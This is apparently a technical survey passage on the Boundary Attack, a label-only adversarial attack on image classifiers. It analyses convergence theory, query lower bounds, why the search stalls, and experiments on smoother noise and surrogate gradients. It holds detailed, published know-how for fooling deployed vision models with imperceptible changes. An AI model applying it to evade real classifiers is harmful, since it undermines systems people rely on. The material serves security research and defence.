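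When the function is the squared distance to a fixed point (the sphere function), the algorithm is the blind search described above with automatic step sizes. It shows *linear convergence*, meaning that each further tenfold cut in the distance takes about the same number of queries. Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018) proved in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* that the expected number of queries per cut is proportional to n. Jens Jägersküpper had obtained similar results more than a decade earlier, but they held with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows and gave no definite figure for any particular n.

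The difficulty in the proof is the step size. A search whose steps are far too short makes almost no progress, however close it is to the optimum, so the distance alone doesn't show how well the search is doing. Akimoto and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the distance plus a penalty for steps that are much too short or too long. They showed that this sum falls by an amount of order 1/n per query on average, because the point gets closer when the step size is reasonable and the one-fifth rule corrects the step size when it isn't.

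They also proved that cutting the distance tenfold takes at least about 0.58n queries on average, or 87,000 for a photograph, a twentieth of the model's 11.4n. To derive this limit, they compared the method with an imaginary search that draws a random direction and always moves the best possible distance along it. Even that search reduces the logarithm of the distance by at most 1/n per step on average, about five times the model's best gain. Perfect step sizes would therefore bring only a limited improvement, since most of the queries result from choosing directions blindly.

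The constant 0.2025 follows from another of their results. For large n, the probability that a step shortens the distance by a share of at least ρ/n approaches

$$F\left(-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}-\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)$$

Integrating this expression over all positive ρ gives the average gain used above. The same expression gives the chance that a complete Boundary Attack move succeeds on a flat boundary, if ρ and σ are the suitably scaled sizes of the move's inward and sideways steps.

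Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth*, extended the analysis to a wide class of bowl-shaped functions. In the long run, the logarithm of the distance falls by at most 1/n per query and by at least an amount of order L/(nU), where L and U are the bowl's smallest and largest curvatures. The algorithm doesn't need to know L or U, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind for other derivative-free methods required that knowledge.

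For a quadratic bowl, Morinaga and colleagues replaced nU with the sum of the curvatures in all n directions. If all the curvatures are equal, the speed is again of order 1/n. If half of the directions curve 100 times as sharply as the others, the sum is about 50 times what it would be if all curved gently, and the guaranteed speed drops by the same factor. The sum divided by the smallest curvature acts as an effective number of dimensions, which can be far larger than n. In experiments with up to 10,000 dimensions, they observed speeds of at most roughly 0.1/n, about half of the idealised 0.2025/n.

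These results apply to the Boundary Attack only by analogy, though a fairly close one. A line drawn from the target image enters the decision region at a distance that depends on the line's direction, and the attack searches for a direction that minimises this entry distance. When each line enters the region only once and the current image lies exactly on the boundary, a sideways step preserves the image's label if and only if the entry distance in the new direction is no greater than in the current one. The attack would then be a (1+1) evolution strategy acting on directions. For a flat boundary, the entry distance curves equally in all directions near its minimum, which is why the estimate of 5.7n resembles the result for the sphere function.

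A proof would have to deal with the label condition. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, studied when the algorithm is certain to approach an optimum from any starting point, even if the function has jumps. One of his examples adds a penalty of 1 to the squared distance everywhere inside a given set. For short steps, this is similar to forbidding the set altogether, as the Boundary Attack does with images that have lost the label. His theorem requires that, away from the optimum, sufficiently short steps succeed more often than the algorithm's target rate, normally one in five.

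A blind search on a flat boundary often fails this requirement. A very short random step from the boundary both keeps the label and comes closer to the target with probability θ/360, with θ in degrees. At the two-pixel dead end (3, 0), this is 19.9 percent. The probability is below the required one fifth whenever θ is below 72 degrees, which happens when the image is less than 3.2 times as far from the target as the nearest adversarial one. The theorem's guarantee then doesn't apply, and the strategy may shrink its steps until it stops too early. Glasmachers notes that the requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the strategy may still succeed. The Boundary Attack's separate sideways step removes this obstacle on a flat boundary, because very short sideways steps keep the label almost half the time at any angle above zero.

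The newest result also covers functions with more than one minimum. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, studied a strategy that draws several candidates at once and moves toward a weighted average of the best ones. If it starts close enough to a local minimum with a small enough step size, it converges linearly to that minimum with a probability as near to 1 as desired. The probability cannot reach 1 because Gaussian noise can always move the search out of the minimum's neighbourhood. The proof needs a smooth function whose slope is zero at the minimum and which curves upward in every direction. The squared distance to the target image has no such minimum on the decision boundary, because it still slopes downward there and only the label condition stops the search from moving closer to the target.

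Brendel and colleagues gave no convergence proof for the Boundary Attack, and none of these theorems covers it. The theorems about speed have no label condition, and the strategies they describe don't use separate sideways and inward steps, clipping, or two independently changing step sizes. HopSkipJump, a later hard-label attack that also learns from rejected moves, has a convergence theorem.

### Limits that apply to any search

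Other theorems concern how many queries an attacker needs with the best possible method. Nelson and colleagues worked this out for classifiers with two regions, one of them convex. The attacker wants an image with the required label whose distance from the target is at most a chosen multiple of the minimum. The number of queries needed depends heavily on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures distance.

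Suppose the target image's own region is convex. The number of queries is then manageable if distance is measured as the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The set of points within a given L1 distance of the target has only 2n corners, so the attacker can check the whole set with 2n of the equal-distance probes described earlier. Repeating this at different distances narrows down the minimum. If the attacker initially knows the minimum to within a factor of 1,000 and wants an image within 10 percent of it, the bound is about 14n queries, or 2.1 million for a photograph.

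The image that method finds differs from the target in a single coordinate, and in practice the necessary change may be too large, since a pixel value can't exceed 255. Nelson and colleagues don't face this limit because they let the attacker submit any point.

With L2 distance, which the Boundary Attack uses, the number of queries becomes astronomical. To guarantee an image within a factor c of the minimum, any method needs, in the worst case, at least

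$$\left(\frac{c^2}{c^2-1}\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries. For an MNIST digit, with 784 coordinates, and a result up to twice as far away as the best one, this is more than 10⁴⁸. The reason is that a ball has no corners. After many failed probes at the same distance, the attacker knows only that the region between the probes is safe for the classifier. A nearer image with the required label could still be hiding in a gap, and the number of probes needed to close all the gaps grows exponentially with n.

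If the region with the required label is convex instead, L2 distance is no longer an obstacle in principle. Nelson and colleagues used a method that samples points throughout the region by a random walk and repeatedly cuts away the part that can't contain a better image. The number of queries grows roughly as n⁵, which is about 8 × 10²⁵ for a photograph, so the method is efficient only in theory.

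Neural networks generally have regions of neither kind, so the methods don't carry over, but the exponential lower bound does. An attack guaranteed to find a near-optimal image for every possible classifier would also have to find one for classifiers with a convex region, so no hard-label attack can offer this guarantee with a realistic number of queries. The bound concerns the worst classifier, and particular ones can be much easier. For example, a flat boundary makes both regions convex, yet the idealised search then needs only a multiple of n queries.

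A weaker lower bound holds for any convex measure of distance when the target's region is convex. In the worst case, the attacker needs at least n queries. With fewer, the queried points that returned the target's label all lie in a flat slice of the space, so the answers remain consistent with a classifier whose boundary comes much closer to the target somewhere outside that slice.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, examined the attacker's uncertainty about the classifier. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm, the correct labels and the distribution of the data, and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know which examples the classifier was trained on. After a limited number of queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input by at most a fixed amount. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors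 as the best plan based on full knowledge of the classifier. The Boundary Attack's task is different because it concerns one image and allows queries until the end.

Their main theorem rests on a counting argument. Suppose no single plan works for more than a share r of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability p, the attacker needs at least p/r different plans to choose from. A series of q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q plans, so

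$$q \ge \log_2\frac{p}{r}$$

The more varied the possible decision boundaries, the smaller r is and the more queries the attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy. The logarithm keeps the bound low, however. If each plan works for only one classifier in a million and the attacker wants to succeed 99 percent of the time, the bound is only 20 queries.

The bound is stronger for classifiers with a lot of independent local detail, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke analysed one trained on points scattered along two parallel line segments, one for each class. Its boundary depends on the local arrangement of the points, so learning its shape in one place helps the attacker little in distant places, and the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training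 examples. If the boundary were a single straight line, two binary searches would locate it approximately, regardless of the number of examples.

Their other example is a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres with an ellipsoidal boundary. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has about n² adjustable numbers, so an attack with about n² queries seems feasible. They proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n, but only for a simplified model in which the network's errors form one randomly placed cap on a sphere. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

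Another theorem implies that attacking an accurate classifier takes more queries if its errors don't concentrate on particular inputs. In one experiment with 500-dimensional spheres, the network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet small changes could cause errors on half of all inputs. If every input were equally prone to error, the theorem implies that an attack would need about 64 queries.

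Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to any accurate classifier so that attacks need more queries. The guaranteed number of queries is proportional to the gap between the classes divided by the product of √n and the size of the allowed change. For a photograph, ignoring the unspecified constant, the guarantee would reach 1,000 queries only for changes smaller than about 1/388,000 of the gap.

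## Why the search can stall before it reaches the best image

The query estimates so far assume a flat boundary and the best possible step size. On a real classifier, the search can stall for three reasons. Its steps may shrink so fast that it hardly moves. It may reach an image that no small move can improve, although one closer to the target exists elsewhere. Or the part of the decision region where it started may not extend close to the target. The distance also stops falling when the search has found the best image, so the searcher can't tell from the distance alone whether the search has stalled.

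### Steps that shrink without end

Adjusting the step size by the success rate makes sense only if short steps succeed more often than long ones. They do for smooth functions without constraints. Glasmachers showed that the success rate approaches one half as the steps get shorter, wherever such a function has a slope. A search that fails too often can therefore recover by shortening its steps.

Shortening the steps can fail to help a blind search on a flat decision boundary. Very short steps succeed only if they fall within a wedge of angle θ, so a fraction θ/360 of them succeed. The wedge has the same angle at every scale, so even shorter steps succeed no more often. If θ is below 72 degrees, fewer than one fifth of the steps succeed, and the one-fifth rule keeps shortening them.

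The figure of 72 degrees is a worst case because it assumes the image is exactly on the boundary. After a successful step, the image is usually slightly inside the region, where more steps keep the label. Even when θ is close to zero, 20 percent of steps succeed if the image is inside the boundary by half a standard deviation of the noise. The average success rate therefore depends on the image's typical distance from the boundary. If the step size changes slowly, this distance roughly follows an exponential distribution, whose mean is the distance at which moves toward and away from the boundary balance. By this estimate, the average success rate falls to 20 percent at about 37 degrees, so a search that follows the one-fifth rule would stall around there. The image would then be 25 percent farther from the target than the nearest image with the required label. Aiming for a 10 percent success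 rate instead would lower the threshold to about 18 degrees and the extra distance to about 5 percent.

The step size can collapse quickly. Suppose a tenth of the steps succeed, and the rule lengthens the step by 2 percent after each success and shortens it by half a percent after each failure. The step then halves about every 280 queries. After 5,600 queries it is about a millionth of its original length, and the remaining moves add up to a negligible distance.

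In *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces*, Kramer (2008) proved that the step size shrinks too early at a constraint boundary when a search keeps one current point and uses a rule like Rechenberg's. The proof uses a simplified model of the random changes, which Kramer checked by experiment. The nearest adversarial image always lies on such a boundary, and Kramer notes that the optimum of a practical problem quite often does too.

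Glasmachers also proved that a search can get stuck for good at some points where the success rate falls to zero as the steps shrink. This can happen if the success rates at all the step sizes in an unbroken run of failures, each of which shortens the step, add up to a finite total. The search can then start with a step so short that it will probably never leave the point. For example, suppose the success rate is proportional to the step length and starts at 0.1 percent, and each failure shortens the step by 5 percent. The total is 0.1 percent divided by 0.05, or 2 percent, so the search has at most a 2 percent chance of ever moving again.

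In one example, the target is at the origin, and a ball of penalised points with radius 0.5 is centred at distance 1 from it. The search is directly behind the ball, at distance 1.5 from the target. A path around the ball leads steadily closer to the target, so the search is not at a local minimum. But nearly every short step that would bring it closer to the target enters the ball, and the few that avoid it land in a sliver that gets thinner relative to the step length as the steps shrink.

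In another example, the obstacle is a long strip, one unit wide, and the search has to slide along its edge to get around the end. The boundary angle is smallest at that end, where its tangent is the sideways distance to the target measured in strip widths. The one-fifth rule is certain to work only if this distance is more than about 3.1. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text says that the distance must be large enough.)

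Other ways of adjusting the step size can fail too. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, studied a strategy that lengthens its steps when recent moves point the same way and shortens them when the moves cancel out, rather than counting failures. In each round it draws several candidates, redraws any that violate the constraint, and moves to the best one, even if that is worse than the current point. The task was to go as far as possible along a slope with a flat constraint in the way, so the steps should have kept growing forever.

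In a simplified version of the strategy that looks only at the latest move, the logarithm of the step size provably changes at a constant average rate in the long run. If that rate is negative, the steps shrink toward zero and the search stalls. In two-dimensional simulations of the full version, with 5, 10 or 20 candidates per round, the steps grew when the constraint angle θ (here the same as the boundary angle) was large and shrank toward zero when it was small. The number of candidates needed to prevent this shrinkage grew roughly as 1/θ, so no fixed number works at every angle. Changing the damping of the step size could make the steps grow at every angle, but the strategy then also diverged on the sphere function, where it should have converged.

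An adversarial search reduces its boundary angle as it improves, so it eventually reaches the angles at which such strategies fail. This matters little if it happens late, because at 10 degrees the image is only 1.5 percent farther away than the nearest adversarial image.

### What separate sideways and inward steps change

The Boundary Attack avoids this collapse on a flat boundary because its sideways steps fail only if they change the label. At any angle above zero, about half of the short sideways steps leave the label unchanged.

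After a successful sideways step moves the image a length t in the useful direction, the image can move inward by t tan θ before it meets the boundary. When θ is 10 degrees, that distance is 18 percent of t, and any shorter inward step succeeds. Shortening the steps therefore raises the success rates as intended, toward 50 percent for sideways steps and 100 percent for inward steps. A blind search starting on the boundary at the same angle succeeds in only 2.8 percent of attempts, however short its steps.

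Sideways steps also let the search get around Glasmachers's ball. The sphere of images at distance 1.5 touches the ball at a single point, so every short sideways step stays outside the ball. After turning 0.1 radian, the search can move about 1 percent closer, and after turning more than 30 degrees, the ball no longer blocks its path.

The two step sizes have to change independently, however. Suppose a search of full-size photographs always makes the inward step a thousandth as long as the sideways one. From a point on a flat boundary, a short complete move then succeeds with probability

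$$F\left(-\frac{0.388}{\tan\theta}\right)$$

where F is the normal distribution function used earlier. The length of the move doesn't appear in this formula. The success rate is 35 percent at 45 degrees and 20 percent at 25 degrees. Below that, a rule that aims for 20 percent could shrink both steps without end, just as in the blind search.

Creases in the boundary can also bring the collapse back. Where two flat pieces of boundary meet, a sideways step may have to stay on the right side of both. If the directions that do so span an angle of 60 degrees, only one short step in six succeeds, and making the steps shorter doesn't help. Glasmachers analysed a similar shape, a valley with straight sides and a sharp crease along its floor. His guarantee for the one-fifth rule no longer holds once the sides are about 1.4 times as steep as the floor, and he notes that simulations show premature convergence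 when the sides are steep enough.

Creases probably cause more trouble in the targeted setting. To return "Dalmatian", the network must score that label above every other one, so at a corner where three labels meet, the image has to satisfy two conditions at once. In the untargeted setting any wrong label is enough, which leaves more directions open at a corner. Many networks also have creases within the boundary between two labels, because the networks are piecewise linear.

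### Local minima

Even with suitable step sizes, the search can end at a *local minimum*, an image closer to the target than any nearby image with the required label. A closer image with that label may exist elsewhere, but to reach it the search would first have to move away from the target, which greedy acceptance does not allow.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended at essentially two minima. Both were about equally far from the original, so it hardly mattered which one a run found. This is good evidence that local minima exist, but one image isn't enough to show how much worse they usually make the result. Ten runs can also miss a minimum that is hard to reach. If each run had a one in ten chance of finding a much better image, there was still a 35 percent chance that all ten would miss it.

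The Boundary Attack's targeted results suggest that stalling can have a larger effect. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the attack's median L2 distance was about 32 percent greater than that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, so for at least some photographs it missed a nearer image with the required label. In the untargeted setting on the same network, its median distance was about 29 percent smaller than theirs. Local minima would explain the difference, since an untargeted search can end in any of many classes, while a targeted search must end in one. Creases or runs that stopped too early would also explain it, and the medians aren't enough to separate these causes.

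At a local minimum on a smooth boundary, the line to the target is perpendicular to the boundary, so θ is zero. Whether an image with θ = 0 is a local minimum depends on how the boundary curves there. If the boundary is flat or curves away from the target, moving along it increases the distance to the target. If it curves around the target more tightly than the sphere that is centered on the target and passes through the image, moving along it reduces the distance. A local minimum must be one in all 150,527 sideways directions, so if the boundary curves more tightly than the sphere in even one of them, the image can still be moved closer to the target.

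The search may still have trouble finding a way out of a saddle. Glasmachers considered a saddle in two dimensions, which rises in one direction and falls in the other. When the rise is 100 times as sharp as the fall, about 6 percent of short steps lead downward. In his simulations, the (1+1) evolution strategy got past such saddles without trouble, but he had no proof that it always would.

The odds are much worse for a photograph, because a random step moves only about 1/388 of its length in any one direction. Suppose the boundary is flat in every direction except one, in which it curves around the target 10,000 times as tightly as the sphere. Only about one short sideways step in 10,000 would then keep the label. Shortening the steps doesn't raise this share, so δ can shrink toward zero as well. The search may therefore stall at a point that isn't a local minimum, because it is very unlikely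 to find a direction that leads closer to the target.

### Whether the region offers a path

Small steps can't reach the best image if the decision region consists of separate pieces and the search starts in the wrong one. For example, a search that starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian would miss an isolated pocket of "Dalmatian" images close to the cat, unless a step happened to jump the gap.

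Research on the shape of decision regions suggests that this is unusual. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues studied several deep image classifiers and found that they could often connect two images with the same label by a continuous, nearly straight path on which the label never changed (recounted in Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*).

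Those paths joined images that both belonged to the class in the ordinary way. The search needs a path from a Dalmatian to something that looks like a cat. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, constructed paths of this kind with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. It starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it does the following:

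1. It computes the gradient of the network's loss for the label "goose".
2. It takes the direction to the terrier and removes the part that lies along the gradient, so that a short move leaves the confidence roughly unchanged.
3. It moves a fraction of the way in the remaining direction.
4. It adds a small change that raises the confidence in "goose", to make up for any loss caused by curvature.

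The algorithm stops if the confidence falls too far below that of the source image. Like the Boundary Attack, it moves toward the target while keeping the same label, but it uses the gradient to find a safe direction.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tried it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets each. They tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to resist adversarial images. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between the final image and its target, in brightness levels out of 255. It also shows the network's confidence in the source label, both for the source image and averaged along the straight line from the source image to the final image.

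| Network | Difference from target, in levels | Confidence at the source | Confidence along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On the ordinary networks, the final images were nearly indistinguishable from their targets. The region around a goose photograph therefore seems to have long limbs that reach close to images of all kinds, a shape Balasubramanian and colleagues describe as star-like. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the limbs have gaps between them, and the average confidence inside triangles formed by a source image and two of its final images was only 0.56.

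On the adversarially trained DeiT-S, the final images contained visible traces of the source. A label-only search that ends far from its target on such a network may not have stalled, because the region of images with the required label may not come much closer to the target.

These paths show that small moves can lead from an ordinary image almost to the target, but not that random moves will find such a path. The algorithm also keeps the confidence high, which is stricter than keeping the label, so its final images may not be the nearest ones in the region. The Boundary Attack's targeted results on VGG-19 correspond to a difference of about 0.8 levels, smaller than any in the table, though the network and photographs were different.

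Some adversarial images may be harder to reach. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used a standard targeted attack, which changes an image slightly until the network gives it another label. For 1,000 pairs, they then drew a straight line from the resulting image to an ordinary image with that label. The network's median confidence in the label was high at both ends and close to zero in between. A curved path may still connect the two ends, so this doesn't prove that each label's region is split into separate pieces. But a search from an ordinary image may not have a direct route to every adversarial image near the target.

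Swaminathan and Akgün next asked whether decision regions have holes. They joined four images with the same predicted label by same-label paths into a closed loop, then tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region. Their program divided the surface into four-sided patches and tested sample points in each. If a point had the wrong label, the program split the patch into four and used the network's gradients to move stray corners back into the region. It accepted a patch if all the sampled points had the right label, or if the corners did and the patch was smaller than a limit equivalent to changing every pixel by half a brightness level.

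The program filled all 6,000 loops tested, 1,000 on each of six ImageNet classifiers. Some loops were much harder to fill than others. Depending on the classifier, 6.5 to 41.5 percent needed no subdivision, while the average surface had about 4,500 to 24,200 patches.

The method's success on the trained networks was not automatic, because it failed in other tests. In a check that it could fail, run on an artificial region with a known hole, it left the surface unfinished when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, but missed the hole when the radius was a quarter of a level or less. It also failed on 643 of 1,520 loops in untrained networks whose scores had been adjusted so that they didn't put nearly every image in one class.

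Sampling can still lead to errors. In a closer check of two finished surfaces, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. Unlike images in an attack, the intermediate images also didn't have to stay within the valid pixel range.

For the Boundary Attack, the paths around the loops matter more than the surfaces across them, because a hole doesn't stop a search that can go around it. The four sides of each loop give a total of 24,000 same-label paths between ordinary images, which supports the earlier finding that such images usually lie in one connected piece. For 61 loops, Swaminathan and Akgün had to substitute other images or rerun a missing result. All the corners were ordinary images that the network gave the label to, so the study could have missed small isolated pockets with that label near images of other classes.

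Greedy acceptance also requires more than connectedness. Even in a region that is in one piece and has no holes, the search may have to move away from the target before it can get closer. The search needs a path along which the distance to the target never rises, and none of these studies tested for one.

### Remedies

Restarting from a different image helps most against local minima, because each run has another chance to end at a better one. If one run in five finds the better image, ten runs have an 89 percent chance of finding it at least once. But Brendel and colleagues measured 1.2 million queries for one full run, so ten runs would take 12 million. On the image they attacked ten times, the repeats would have gained almost nothing.

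In the targeted setting, a searcher with 100 Dalmatian photographs could choose a starting image more carefully by running a ten-query binary search from each one toward the cat and starting from the closest boundary point. This takes about 1,000 queries, far fewer than the rest of the search. It is unclear how much this helps, because the closest point on a straight line may not lead to the closest final image. Brendel and colleagues found that their attack was very stable across starting points. On the ordinary ResNet-50, Level Set Traversal also came about equally close to its targets from different source images. Both results suggest that any reasonable starting image will often do, at least on networks without special training.

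Another option is to accept some moves that keep the label but increase the distance. In simulated annealing, a standard form of random search, the probability of accepting such a move falls as the increase grows. In principle, this lets the search escape a local minimum. In a photograph, however, the search would have to move in the right direction among more than 150,000, and most moves that increase the distance would only waste queries.

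Accepting worse moves doesn't by itself prevent the step size from collapsing. The strategy that Chotard and colleagues studied routinely accepts them, yet its steps still collapsed at small angles. One of two other remedies they point to is to repair a candidate that violates the constraint by moving it back to the boundary, instead of drawing a new one. *Analysis of a Repair Mechanism for the (1, λ)-ES*, by Arnold, derives a condition on the settings of the step-size rule for such a method. According to Chotard and colleagues, later work by Arnold showed that, with repair, fixed settings can work at every angle. A hard-label search has no direct way to locate the boundary, so it would need several queries to repair each image.

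The other remedy is to change the shape of the noise. In *A (1+1)-CMA-ES for constrained optimisation*, Arnold and Hansen used rejected steps to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then reduced the noise in that direction. This let their search approach the boundary and still move along it. On a flat boundary, reducing that noise tenfold has the same effect as changing the boundary angle from 10 degrees to 60, which raises the success rate of short blind steps from 2.8 to 17 percent. But storing the full shape of the noise for a photograph takes a table of 150,528 × 150,528 numbers, or about 90 gigabytes in single precision, so a search of full-size images would need a more compact description.

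## Experiments on the basic search and on better random moves

To find out how close the Boundary Attack gets to the best possible image, Brendel and colleagues compared it with attacks that have access to the network's internals. They drew 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet, and used five undefended networks. The comparison attacks included Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings and DeepFool, which treats the network's boundaries as flat, moves to the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from there.

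The table gives the results for the untargeted setting. Each figure is the median squared L2 distance from the target image divided by the number of coordinates, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A smaller figure means a more successful attack.

| Network | Boundary Attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 network | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
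| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

After square roots are taken, the Boundary Attack's median distance on ResNet-50 was 15 percent greater than DeepFool's and 33 percent smaller than Carlini and Wagner's. An attack with access to gradients could always do at least as well as a label-only search by ignoring them, so the second result shows that Carlini and Wagner's attack, as configured, failed to find nearer images for some of the photographs. In the targeted setting, Carlini and Wagner's attack did better than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the required label was the next class in the list, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 16 percent and 5 percent greater, respectively. The gap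 was widest on VGG-19.

Because the Boundary Attack sees only labels, it needed many more queries than attacks that use gradients. Over 20 images on ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million queries and no gradients. DeepFool ran the network about 7 times and computed 37 gradients, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 runs and 16,000 gradients.

### Why 10,000 queries and 1.2 million are both right

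The figure of 1.2 million queries is an average for untargeted runs that continued until the search could make no further progress. It is much higher than the 10,000 or so in the Dalmatian example because that figure counts only the queries needed before the picture plainly looked like a cat to a person.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, ran the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs as a baseline for their own method. On ResNet-50 in the targeted setting, the root-mean-square difference from the target image was about 29 brightness levels out of 255 after 10,000 queries, and 3.9 after 100,000. A difference of 29 levels is heavy noise, but the subject of the photograph is still recognizable. In the untargeted setting, the difference was 17 levels after 10,000 queries and 1.4 after 100,000.

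At convergence, the untargeted median that Brendel and colleagues report for ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.08 levels. (The comparison is rough, because the photographs differ and one study reports averages while the other reports medians.) So most of the 1.2 million queries make changes that nobody can see. Ordinary image files couldn't store most of these changes, because they round values to whole levels. With a root-mean-square change of 0.08 levels, at most 2.6 percent of the values can differ by half a level or more, and rounding removes the rest.

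In the flat-boundary model, progress is also fast at first and then slow, with the later improvements taking many queries. An attacker who wants a convincing adversarial image rather than the one closest to the original can stop early, and most later research has concentrated on this early stage.

### Smoother noise, masks and borrowed gradients

Brendel and colleagues were surprised that plain Gaussian noise worked so well. They expected further gains from a proposal distribution fitted to the network, or from one that adapted to recent successes and failures.

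Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, kept greedy acceptance and changed the noise in three ways. First, they replaced Gaussian noise with *Perlin noise*, which is used to generate textures in computer graphics. Perlin noise varies smoothly across the picture, so neighbouring pixels change together and the result looks like soft blotches instead of grain. They chose it because photographs are smooth in much the same way and because many defences filter out fine grain.

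Next, they added a mask that multiplies the noise at each coordinate by the current difference between the image and its target. The search then rescales the whole change to the intended length. If the two images have similar backgrounds, the noise concentrates on the object in the middle. The mask is meant to avoid changing parts that already match the target, since those changes would have to be undone later. *Polishing Decision Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (2020) reached a similar rule by calculating which noise variance minimises the distance left after one step.

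The mask can keep the search stuck at a dead end. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel already matches the target at (3, 0), so the mask sets that pixel's noise to zero and the search can't get out. Exact matches are probably too rare in photographs for this to matter much.

The last change uses gradients from a *surrogate*, a second network whose parameters the searcher knows. The search computes a direction that raises the surrogate's score for the required label, keeps the sideways part of that direction, and mixes it with the random noise. If the direction is unhelpful, the noise can still produce useful moves, so the search slows down but doesn't fail outright.

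The test used an Inception-v3 network and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen required label. Each run had at most 15,000 queries. The table shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each point.

| Noise | 2,500 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 10% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate gradients | 10% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Mask | 13% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
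| Mask and surrogate | 15% | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Perlin | 18% | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Perlin and surrogate | 17% | 32% | 50% | 60% |
| Perlin and mask | 25% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 29% | 48% | 69% | 85% |

After 15,000 queries, Perlin noise had raised the success rate by 24 percentage points and the mask had raised it by 11. Together they raised it by 47, more than the sum of their separate gains. Plain noise took all 15,000 queries to succeed on a third of the photographs. Perlin noise almost reached that rate in 5,000 queries, and Perlin noise with the mask did so in fewer.

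The surrogate helped much less. Adding it to the other two changes gained 5 points by the end but lost 3 points at 10,000 queries. This surrogate was a poor match for the network under attack, since a direct transfer attack through it succeeded on only 9 percent of the photographs. Better surrogates can help more. In a competition against defended networks, with only 1,000 queries per image, Perlin noise reduced the median L2 distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and gradients from two other surrogates reduced it to 9.5.

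A run counted as a success once its L2 distance fell below 25.89, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is the distance between two colour images of 299 × 299 pixels when every value differs by 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels. Brunner and colleagues chose this threshold to include attacks that limit the largest change to any one value. It is loose, since the original Boundary Attack's median targeted distance on VGG-19, measured per coordinate, is about 16 times smaller.

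They also replaced the rule for adjusting the step sizes, because recent success rates were too noisy in runs this short. Their version starts with δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.002 and shortens both steps as failures accumulate. It restores both to full length after one success or 50 failures in a row, so the steps can't shrink indefinitely. Plain noise often reached 50 failures, while Perlin noise seldom did, which fits the idea that smooth moves keep the label more often.

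Brunner and colleagues' rule wastes queries late in the run because it resets δ to 0.05 after every success. In the flat-boundary model, the best δ has fallen to 0.0055 when the image is twice as far away as the nearest adversarial image. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge such waste beyond about 10,000 queries. Their rule suits a search for a passable image, but the original rule is better for finding the nearest one.

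### How much of the useful direction smooth noise contains

The theory of sideways steps may explain these gains. If a space of k dimensions contains a share s of the useful direction, drawing noise from that space instead of all n dimensions should speed up the search by a factor of sn/k. We can estimate s from the experiments in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018).

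They generated smooth noise with the cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequency) to fine ones (high frequency). They drew random strengths for the broadest waves and set the rest to zero. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 dimensions, a sixty-fourth of the original number.

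One test, without any search, measured how often ResNet-50 made a mistake on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after random noise of a fixed length was added to them. Noise drawn from all frequencies caused the fewest mistakes, and noise drawn from the lowest eighth of frequencies caused the most overall.

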